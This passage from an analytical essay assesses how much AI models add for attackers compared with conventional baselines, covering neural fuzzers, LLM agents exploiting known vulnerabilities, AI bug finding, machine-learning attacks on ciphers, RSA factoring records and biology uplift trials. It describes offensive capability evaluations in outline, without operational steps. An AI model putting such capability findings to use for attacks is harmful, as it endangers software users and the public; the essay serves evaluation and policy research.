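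NEUZZ researchers She, Pei and colleagues (2024) argued in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* that the re-test's main conclusion was "entirely wrong" because of errors in MLFuzz. They listed a fault in how it initialised programs that stay running between inputs, a program crash, and mistakes in collecting the training data and the results. They also objected that the re-test had trained NEUZZ on noisy data. After correcting these problems, they ran NEUZZ again on four programs, and it beat AFL.

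These are specific complaints about code, and a neural fuzzer trained on the wrong data will do badly. If She and colleagues are right, the re-test's scores for NEUZZ are too low, and NEUZZ may have been a real improvement on the AFL of 2018. But four programs are far fewer than 23, and She and colleagues compared NEUZZ only with AFL. AFL++ didn't exist in 2018, but by 2024 it was the obvious fuzzer for an attacker to use, so we still don't know from the reply whether NEUZZ would have given that attacker any advantage.

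*Evaluating and Improving*, a 2022 study by another group, provides further evidence that doesn't depend on MLFuzz. It tested NEUZZ and a successor, MTFuzz, on 28 programs and found that their coverage was unstable and that neither the neural networks nor the methods for changing inputs helped consistently. The group was sympathetic to the approach and went on to propose an improved version.

In this dispute, each side got its best results from the tools it knew best. One remedy is to let each tool's developers check its set-up before the comparison.

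### A scanner that couldn't win

By 2024, attention had moved from specialised neural networks to LLM agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. That April, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published a widely reported test, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet fixed.

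Their agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, exploited 13 of 15 such vulnerabilities, or 87 per cent. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two free security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. At first sight, the agent beat the conventional tools.

But the agent received the public description of each vulnerability, while the scanners had to find the flaws themselves. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 7 per cent. This is the fairer figure to compare with the scanners' zero, but one success is too few to show that the agent was better.

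The scanners were also the wrong kind of tool for the task. ZAP probes websites for common mistakes, but the 15 vulnerabilities included flaws in container software and a Python package. Metasploit is mainly a library of ready-made attacks, and a person normally picks the one that fits. Neither tool can read a description of a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Their scores of zero therefore only confirm what was already clear from their design, that they don't do this task on their own.

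The security researcher Chris Rohlf suggested public exploit code as a better comparison. He noted that simple exploit code for most of the vulnerabilities was already public and that the agent could search the web. It might therefore have found and adapted existing code, which is much less alarming than inventing an attack. Readers couldn't check which explanation was right because Fang and colleagues had not published full records of what the agent did or their prompts, which they said OpenAI had asked them to withhold.

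A strong baseline for this study would have been a person with modest skills, or a simple script, with the same descriptions and the same web search. If public code existed, either might have succeeded often. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show how much the agent added to what an attacker could already do. It does show that GPT-4 was far ahead of the other models, since they all had the same information and tools. It also shows that an agent could turn a written notice into a working attack with no person involved, which matters to anyone slow to install updates.

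### Agents against static analysers

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better comparison. It tested two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, against four static analysers. It also tested five specialised detectors, which use a language model for fixed steps in a larger analysis. The tools searched whole C, C++ and Java projects for 265 known vulnerabilities, and the agents had no internet access.

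The agents Claude Code and Codex found 192 and 165 of the 265 vulnerabilities, while CodeQL, the only static analyser that covered every type of flaw in the test, found 37. The AI tools found most of the vulnerabilities that the static analysers did. In this test, AI would have found many vulnerabilities that an attacker already running the static analysers would have missed.

The specialised detectors did much worse on C and C++ code. One found two of the 110 vulnerabilities and another found none, while CodeQL found 15. Switching the detectors to the newer GPT-5.4 barely increased the number they found, although Codex found 66 with the same model. The detectors' fixed steps seem to have prevented the model from using its abilities, so a researcher who had tested only these detectors would have greatly underestimated how well AI can find vulnerabilities.

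Li and colleagues then strengthened the baseline. Many projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a static analyser without a list of them can't detect when a program fails to release memory. They gave CodeQL and three AI tools a complete list of these functions and reran all four tools on the test's 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
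|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| RepoAudit (specialised detector) | 0 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Codex | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

Codex found 11 times as many leaks as CodeQL without the list and 1.6 times as many with it, and its lead shrank from 31 leaks to 17. The agents still beat CodeQL, but the first ratio is a poor measure of AI's advantage because it mostly reflects a few function names that CodeQL lacked.

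Which result is the right baseline depends on the attacker. A beginner would probably run CodeQL with its default settings. A skilled analyst would add rules for the project, though perhaps not a complete and correct set, so a realistic figure for an expert with CodeQL lies between 3 and 28. The agents worked out most of the functions for themselves, which may be their main benefit to a beginner.

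Since the 265 vulnerabilities were already public, some of them may have been in the language models' training data. Li and colleagues read the agents' session logs and found no sign that the agents had relied on published reports, although memorized information could affect the results without appearing in the logs. To test the tools on current code, the researchers also ran them on 24 recent projects or parts of projects. Nobody knew how many flaws these contained, so this test measured false alarms.

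The agents were less consistent at avoiding false warnings. In C and C++ projects, 9 per cent of Codex's warnings were false, compared with 74 per cent of Claude Code's and 86 per cent of CodeQL's. In Java projects, the figures were 32, 82 and 77 per cent, so Claude Code did slightly worse than CodeQL. The agents also raised far fewer warnings. CodeQL produced 6,345 for one type of flaw in a single project, more than an attacker or defender would want to check by hand.

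Codex labelled most of these warnings as true or false, even though it was one of the tools in the test. This weakness is probably not serious here, because the researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94 per cent. For each tool in each project, they checked up to five warnings labelled true and five labelled false. Codex raised only 44 warnings, never more than six in one project, so the checks should have covered all of them.

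Codex took about 15 minutes per project on average and cost $5.38, while CodeQL took 21 minutes and had no model fees. Some specialised detectors were far more expensive, and one run cost $1,248. Li and colleagues set no common limit on time or money, and ran each AI tool only once. Small differences between the agents may therefore be chance, but the gap between the agents and the static analysers is too large to be chance.

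### A benchmark without a fuzzer

Li and colleagues did not include fuzzers, which are arguably the stronger conventional tool for finding flaws that crash a program. The newer *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), by Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, includes nearly everything needed to compare AI models with fuzzers, but not the comparison itself. It contains 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. Each challenge has at least one confirmed bug and a working fuzzing harness. A model has 30 minutes to read the code and write inputs that crash the program in as many different ways as possible.

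The researchers tested three Claude models. Opus 4.8 crashed the program in 60 of the 77 challenges, Sonnet 4.6 in 50 and Haiku 4.5 in 35. They ran no conventional fuzzer, and they prevented the models from fuzzing the program under test. They explain that a score would otherwise reflect how long the model had been allowed to fuzz rather than how well it understood the code.

That is a good reason if the aim is to measure understanding. But an attacker doesn't care whether a crash comes from understanding or from a million random tries. To measure what AI adds for an attacker, one would run AFL++ or a similar fuzzer on the same harnesses for the same 30 minutes and count crashes by the same rules. Some of the bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so conventional fuzzers can find some of them, but how many they would find in 30 minutes is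 unknown. Opus 4.8's 60 would be a modest improvement if the fuzzer found 55, but a large one if it found 10.

The benchmark's main score is also easy to misread. Opus 4.8 scored 196 out of 579 points, about a third, but the total includes 195 points for 13 challenges that none of the three models had solved. Sheng and colleagues assigned the highest point values to these challenges because no model had solved them.

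### Mythos Preview and the bugs that survived

The strongest claim for AI bug finding in 2026 came from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and at first gave access only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They could describe only a few because more than 99 per cent had not yet been fixed.

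The main numerical comparisons are between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's earlier models. In a test on Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Another test ran the models on about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded crashes on a five-step severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many as each older model. It also took full control of the program in ten cases, which neither older model did.

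These comparisons measure marginal risk relative to earlier AI, not the gain over a fuzzer. As evidence of that gain, Carlini and colleagues cite how long some bugs had gone undetected. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video-processing library. They write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg bug.

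In one way, this is a very demanding baseline. Years of fuzzing by many people add up to far more computing time than any researcher would use in a head-to-head comparison. A bug that survived it was hard to find with the methods people were actually using, so finding even one shows that the model can do something those methods had not done. The evidence is better for FFmpeg than for OpenBSD, because the announcement stresses the age of the OpenBSD bug and the system's reputation rather than a record of fuzzing.

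But a test on surviving bugs can't show which method is better overall, because developers have already fixed the bugs that fuzzers found. Suppose a program once had 1,000 bugs, and fuzzers found 900 of them. If an AI system now finds 30 of the remaining 100, it has found bugs that the fuzzers missed. But on the original program it might have found 930 bugs or only 300, and this test can't show which. Testing on bugs that conventional tools have already missed favours the AI, just as PassGAN's LinkedIn test favoured conventional tools by using passwords that had already been cracked.

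But the 900 fixed bugs are mostly irrelevant to an attacker today. Only the other 100 are still there to exploit, so they are the right targets for measuring uplift. We don't know how many of them a new conventional search would find. More of the same fuzzing would probably find few in a program like FFmpeg. A skilled person who wrote a new harness for a neglected part of the code might find many more, since old bugs sometimes remain because nobody has tried this.

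Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, call the results technically impressive but object to using a bug's age as evidence of a model's ability. An old bug may sit in code that no attacker can reach. It may also have been known for years to people who kept it secret, since its age shows only that nobody had fixed it in public. This second possibility weakens the claim that everyone had missed these bugs, but the model is still useful to an attacker who didn't already know about them.

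Pesoli and colleagues also warn against quoting the cost of a single success. Anthropic reported that the run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues put the cost at no more than about $417 to $833 per finding, taking "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, before anyone had checked whether each finding mattered. Checking can rule out many findings. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had earlier received 112 bug reports from Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that all 112 were real bugs, but only 22 counted as security vulnerabilities.

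Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for one release of Firefox, 180 of them high-severity. But as Pesoli and colleagues point out, Mozilla's engineers had built the system on their existing fuzzing infrastructure, with automated tests and a process for removing duplicates. The total therefore reflects the model, the tools and the engineers together, and their contributions are hard to separate. Matt Weir's complaint about PassGAN applies here too, because nobody has reported what the same engineers would have found in the same time by adding a new conventional method instead.

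Pesoli and colleagues list what future reports should disclose, including failed runs, false reports, hours of checking and the effort spent building the surrounding software. These figures would show how much money and work an AI search takes, but not how much better it is than a conventional tool. That would also require the conventional tool's result on the same target, which the list omits. For the OpenBSD search, the comparison would mean giving a good fuzzing team the same version of the code and the same $20,000, then counting the confirmed vulnerabilities each side found and how many both found.

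## Did machine-learning attacks on ciphers beat classical ones?

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, has clearer baselines than bug finding. A cipher's designers publish how much work they expect an attack to take, and researchers who find an attack that takes less work publish the new figure. They usually give the work as a power of two. If the best known attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps, the cipher has 64 bits of strength, and each bit it loses halves the attacker's work. Evaluators can compare the work an AI attack takes with the best published figure.

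The best conventional attack can be hard to identify because an attack that needs less of one resource, such as running time, memory or encrypted data collected by the attacker, may need more of another. It can also be hard to run, because many published estimates of these requirements are calculations for attacks that nobody has programmed, so a researcher may have to write the program first.

### A neural network against Speck

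In 2019, the cryptographer Aron Gohr used a neural network to attack Speck, a compact cipher from the US National Security Agency. Speck scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Gohr attacked the smallest variant of Speck, reduced from its normal 22 rounds to 11 and 12.

Gohr's attacks rely on a distinguisher, a test that tells the cipher's output from random data more accurately than guessing. Conventional cryptanalysts build one by calculating how a small difference between two messages is likely to spread through the cipher's rounds. Gohr instead trained a neural network on examples to tell the two kinds of data apart.

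Whether Gohr beat the conventional attacks depends on whether the attacker is shorter of computing time or data. The best earlier attack on 12 rounds, which Itai Dinur published in 2014, takes about 2⁵¹ steps and 2¹⁹ messages. Gohr's takes a little over 2⁴³ steps, nearly 200 times fewer, but it needs 16 times as many messages and succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. *Conditional Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the resources Gohr's attacks need as comparable with those of traditional ones.

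A more interesting claim was that the network used information conventional distinguishers missed. Gohr had released trained networks for five to eight rounds with his code, *deep speck*, so other researchers could examine them. According to *Improving Differential-Neural Distinguisher Model For DES, Chaskey, and PRESENT* (2022), Benamira and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the network had learned a good approximation of the conventional table of differences, plus additional information. This information concerned the differences one and two rounds before the end. Benamira and colleagues then wrote a distinguisher that used it without a neural network and was about as accurate and efficient as Gohr's.

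Gohr's network beat the conventional distinguishers of 2019, so the claim still holds for that year, but by 2021 an attacker could do as well without a network. The AI still deserves some credit for the stronger baseline, because Benamira and colleagues built their distinguisher by studying what the network had learned. Someone who compared the two only in 2021 would see a tie and miss the network's contribution.

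Bao and colleagues later combined Gohr's approach with an improved conventional technique and produced the first practical attack on 13 rounds. As with PassGAN and Hashcat, the combination's success doesn't show how much the network contributed. Running the same attack with a conventional distinguisher in place of the network would measure that contribution.

Some later researchers have built better baselines from the start. *Improved Differential-neural Cryptanalysis for Round-reduced Simeck32/64* (2023) calculates the full distribution of differences for Simeck, a similar cipher, and reports that its networks were still more accurate than this baseline at 9 and 10 rounds. But Gohr's paper had 238 citations by February 2025, according to the *Survey* by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, and the follow-up work varies a lot in its targets, settings and methods of evaluation.

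### SALSA and the lattice benchmark

The second line of work attacks a mathematical problem called learning with errors. Several new encryption schemes depend on it because researchers believe that even a quantum computer couldn't solve it. The attacker sees many pairs (**a**, *b*), where **a** is a list of random numbers and

*b* = **a**·**s** + *e* (mod *q*).

Here **s** is a secret list of numbers, *e* is a small random error, and "mod *q*" means taking the remainder after division by *q*. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal **s**. Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, adopted as a standard in 2024, relies on a version of this problem.

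*SALSA* (2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict *b* from **a**. A network that can do this even slightly better than chance has learned something about the secret, which the researchers then try to extract. The series concentrated on sparse secrets, in which nearly all the numbers are zero. These are easier to find than ordinary secrets, but designers of homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, have considered using them for speed. *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to study them.

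Specialists in conventional attacks objected almost at once. That August, Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková (2023) gave a short conference talk, *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art*, presenting conventional attacks that solved two of the SALSA VERDE problems with hundreds of times less computation. One was a Python script that took about 12 minutes on a single processor core. They had only predictions for the other problems, because nobody had released a program for the best conventional attack.

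Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, ran the machine-learning attack SALSA and three conventional attacks on the same problems. They used settings from Kyber and homomorphic encryption, but made the secrets sparse and raised the number of non-zero entries until each attack failed. Cool & Cruel, a conventional attack from largely the same research group as SALSA, recovered harder secrets than SALSA in all six settings.

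According to the benchmark, the two attacks take similar amounts of time if every step that can run in parallel does so. In the first Kyber setting, this meant 36 hours for SALSA and 28 for Cool & Cruel. But SALSA needed 3,216 processors for the main preparatory step and Cool & Cruel needed 161, so SALSA's computing budget was about 20 times as large.

The standard conventional method, the primal attack, recovered nothing. This made SALSA look better than the usual baseline, although SALSA had lost to Cool & Cruel. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026) attributes the primal attack's failure to how the benchmark ran it. The benchmark gave the attack one processor for up to about 1,300 hours, while SALSA used tens of thousands of processor-hours. It also left out a variant, known since 2001, that suits sparse secrets. An appendix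 to the paper, "how not to misrepresent baseline costs", covers these problems.

They reran the comparison with stronger versions of the primal attack. One of these, Guess + Verify, had existed on paper since 2019, but it had no efficient public program until Pulles and Vié, in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs*, wrote one for graphics processors (GPUs). These are the results for the first Kyber setting:

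| Attack | Non-zero entries in the secret | Secrets recovered | Processor-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA (neural) | 9 | 1 of 10 | about 90,000 | about 2,000 |
| Cool & Cruel | 11 | 2 of 10 | about 4,500 | about 26 |
| Guess + Verify | 11 | 5 of 6 | at most 523 | 6 |
| Guess + Verify | 12 | 4 of 5 | at most 2,773 | 30 |

The table probably understates the conventional attack's lead in one way, because it compares averages over Guess + Verify's successful runs with the other attacks' best runs. It overstates the lead in another way, because Guess + Verify ran on a newer GPU and used a new program for the preparatory step, about ten times faster than the software behind Cool & Cruel. SALSA could use that program too, but even a tenfold reduction would leave it at about 9,000 processor-hours, 17 times as many as Guess + Verify needed for a harder secret.

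The evidence against SALSA is indirect, since Karenin and colleagues tested their attacks against Cool & Cruel and relied on the earlier benchmark for SALSA's results. They also ran Cool & Cruel and a simpler version of the primal attack on the same machine. In one setting the primal attack recovered eight of ten secrets and Cool & Cruel at most three, but in another the primal attack recovered five and Cool & Cruel all ten. The critics also have a stake in the comparison, since Pulles worked on both papers and helped write the faster software. Still, the gap between SALSA and Guess + Verify is too large for these caveats to account for it.

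Karenin and colleagues also argue that SALSA's network seems to have learned a version of a known conventional attack, much as Gohr's network had learned a known table. SALSA therefore showed that a transformer can recover some sparse secrets, but not that this is a good way to do it. None of these attacks threatens Kyber, because they recovered secrets with 9 to 12 non-zero entries out of 512, and an ordinary Kyber secret of that length has more than 300.

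### Claude and HAWK

Gohr and the SALSA researchers chose the method of attack and trained a network to carry out part of it. In 2026, a general-purpose model found a method itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the Firefox and OpenBSD findings, worked with one researcher to find a much faster attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model.

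The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which cut the work of breaking it by far more than half. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no deployed product used HAWK. But to restore its strength, its designers would have had to double the key size, which would have removed much of its appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that they withdrew it instead.

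Anthropic compares the model's attack on HAWK with two years of expert review, during which HAWK passed two rounds of NIST's selection process. This baseline is good for one purpose, showing that the model found something new and important that specialists had missed. The reviewers' job was to find weaknesses, they published what they found, and none of their attacks came close to this one. The result is also easy to check, because the attack runs from start to finish and either recovers the key or doesn't.

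Two years of review is a much vaguer measure of effort, though, because nobody has reported how many people studied HAWK closely or for how long, and reviewers had other candidates to examine. As an invented example, if three specialists had each spent a month on HAWK, the human effort would be about 500 hours. The model's 60 hours are also hard to compare with a person's, because several copies worked in parallel.

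Experts have made late discoveries of this kind without AI. During NIST's earlier competition, researchers completely broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop. So a late break doesn't prove that a model can do what people can't. The speed and price are more impressive, but nobody has reported what a team of lattice specialists could do with the same $100,000.

The $100,000 also covers use of the model but not the researcher's week, the software that coordinated the model's copies, or the time outside experts spent checking the result. Like the $50 quoted for the OpenBSD bug, it is the cost of one success, and Anthropic doesn't say how many other schemes it tried without success. The model also had a lead from earlier work, which had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would permit an attack but hadn't settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK.

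Checking an attack found by AI can take longer than finding it. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds instead of the usual ten, and the attack remains completely impractical. Researchers have scrutinized AES far more than HAWK since AES was adopted in 2001, so the best published attack on AES is a stronger baseline. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

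A fixed set of targets would at least make failures visible. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic and several universities released that July, has 191 tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength ones.

The person working on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. Working alone for a week without AI, that person would almost certainly not have found what two years of review had missed. The uplift was therefore very large compared with what the same person could have done without AI, but it is unknown compared with what a well-funded team of specialists could have done.

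### The RSA records

RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, is secure only if nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that produced it. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such numbers and challenged people to factor them. Anyone can check a claimed solution with one division, but the solution doesn't show which method produced it.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number that was then the largest RSA number anyone had factored. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that Lu seemingly used no AI, though he offered only a remark about "good old paper and pencil", and Cognition's own AI, Devin, gave conflicting accounts.

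Lu can't have found the factors by trying random primes until one divided the number, as the magazine guesses, because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of the necessary length. The team that factored the previous record, RSA-250, in 2020 used a far more efficient method called sieving, and still needed several months and tens of thousands of computers. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". Another Cognition engineer said the work may have taken at least seven months. Existing methods and enough computing power could therefore explain the record without any help from AI.

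The next record did involve AI, according to the headline of PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). RSA-896 is named for its length in bits and has about 270 digits. If the computing needed keeps growing at the rate Thomé described, factoring it should take about three times as much as RSA-260. "With Claude" could mean that the model improved the method, tuned existing software or just kept a long job running.

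Thomé's estimate could help tell these apart, because it predicts how much computing time a factorisation should take with known methods. If a record took close to the predicted time, the AI relied mainly on existing software and hardware, and mostly saved human labour. That could still help an attacker who has the computers but no specialists to run them. If the record took far less time than predicted, the AI may have found a better method. That would matter much more, since today's RSA keys are at least 2,048 bits long, far beyond what known methods can factor on ordinary computers.

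## What do biology studies show against a search engine?

Biology has no equivalent of Hashcat or AFL++, because no program can make a virus by itself. Researchers therefore can't compare an AI system's success rate with a conventional tool's. They have to compare people who have AI with people who don't, and decide what the people without it may use. Since 2024, they have usually allowed only the internet.

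### Demonstrations without a control group

Early tests often had no comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which students with no life sciences background worked with instructors in three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to ask GPT-4 and other chatbots for help conceiving, designing and obtaining agents that could cause a pandemic. The researchers found the results worrying, but described the work as a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment.

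The exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they reported may have come from the talks or from searches. If a few more groups had worked for the same hour with search engines but no chatbots, their results would have given at least a rough estimate of what the chatbots added.

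OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) criticized a series of tests, including OpenAI's own work on GPT-4, for showing only that models would share information relevant to biological threats, not that they made it easier to get than the internet did. OpenAI then ran a controlled study, and its participants' search histories supported this criticism by showing that detailed laboratory papers were easier to find online than the company had expected.

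Attackers already use the internet, which is another reason to compare AI with it. Anthropic notes that people looking for information on weapons once needed printed pamphlets and manuals, then moved to online searches, and will probably move to AI. If so, without chatbots they would still be using search engines. Anthropic's theory is that a good model adds to what websites offer because it can pick out the reliable information when sites contradict each other and answer follow-up questions when a reader gets stuck.

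### RAND and OpenAI, January 2024

The first two controlled studies came out within a week of each other. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the US policy research institute RAND, tested whether language models helped people plan an attack. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played the part of malicious non-state groups. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model.

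Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's study had 15 teams of three. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company, each team had up to 80 hours, the study used two models, and judges scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams with the internet alone. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack.

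This result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. If each of the three conditions had about five teams, one team scoring one point higher would have moved its condition's average by 0.2, almost the whole difference. RAND acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each team, and the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* highlights this limitation. The participants were experts, so the control teams had their own knowledge as well as the internet. The study therefore provides little evidence about beginners.

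OpenAI's larger study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. The time limit hardly mattered, because all but two participants finished, typically in about three hours. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

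On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI also acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. Answers written with GPT-4 also scored slightly higher for completeness, but this may be because language models write long answers, while people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

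The comparison between experts and students does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, because their model refused fewer questions, or by chance. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

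Walsh warned policymakers not to treat either study as conclusive and suggested using both to design better research. That is also their best use now, since the models they tested are far weaker than current ones. The studies' main contribution was to make the internet the standard comparison.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials of weapons-acquisition planning produced much larger differences. In the May 2025 round, Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms and put eight to ten people in each group. Participants had up to two days to write their plans, which biosecurity staff at Deloitte then graded.

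| Resources | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 when Deloitte applied its updated marking scheme to an earlier round. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error, so even the high-scoring plans would have failed as written.

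Anthropic judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but close enough that Anthropic decided not to rule out the danger. The upper threshold, like the fivefold one that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, can be impossible to reach. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too, because the largest possible gain was 75 points.

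With so few people, the ratio also depends heavily on how the control group happened to score. If the ±13 is a margin of error for the average, the internet-only group's true average could be anywhere from 12 to 38 per cent. The Opus 4 group's 63 per cent is 5.3 times the lower figure and 1.7 times the higher one. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans than the internet alone, but it gives only weak support for the 2.53 ratio.

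Few companies have published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's January 2024 study, presumably because it covers only trials of recent models.

Anthropic also ran a harder trial, which shows how a stronger control group can change the result. People with doctorate-level training wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.8 per cent, 1.97 times the score of the internet-only group. In the earlier round, participants with Opus 4 scored 49.8 per cent, 1.82 times the score of their own control group. These ratios imply that the control group scored about 34 per cent in the later round, up from about 27 per cent in the earlier one.

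The later control group may have done better because everyone in that round had four days, compared with two in the earlier round. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but it would have been about 2.4 if Anthropic had reused the weaker control group from the earlier round. Anthropic was right not to reuse it, because the Opus 4.5 group also had four days. But many attackers have extra time too, and here it seems to have improved the internet-only result by about a quarter.

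Anthropic's list of evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, no longer included the acquisition trial, but it did include the virus-protocol trial. Biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group of only six, who had just the internet, but they averaged 4.3 critical errors and none wrote a complete protocol.

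Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors in the same trial, while those with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in the previous trial. The newer model may have been less helpful, but groups of about ten can easily differ this much by chance, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

Some newer tests have no control group. For the Mythos Preview release, ten biologists used the model to write plans for catastrophic scenarios, and graders judged how much it had helped. The human tests Anthropic described for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 were red-teaming and a planning exercise. In the exercise, biologists worked with specialists in using language models to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed it without the model.

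Their opinion of what they could have done without the model may be right, but no group tried the task without it. Red-teamers also rated the model's help on a scale whose lowest score means it added nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. So the search engine is still the baseline, but experts now estimate what it would have provided instead of measuring it. Anthropic already treats these models as potentially able to help beginners make known weapons and restricts them accordingly, so another trial might not change its decisions. But without new trials, outsiders no longer have a series of figures to compare across models.

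### Three laboratory trials

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. Anthropic reports that it found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. When a control group succeeds at nearly everything, AI has little room to improve on it. The trial also suggested that beginners can learn simple laboratory work from the internet better than many experts had assumed.

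*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used a somewhat harder task at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but it describes one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which adds up to two.

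Biologists also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet to rely on. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task had been too easy for the control group. They recommend tasks that very few or no people can complete without AI, and suggest adding obstacles that the control group would find hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples.

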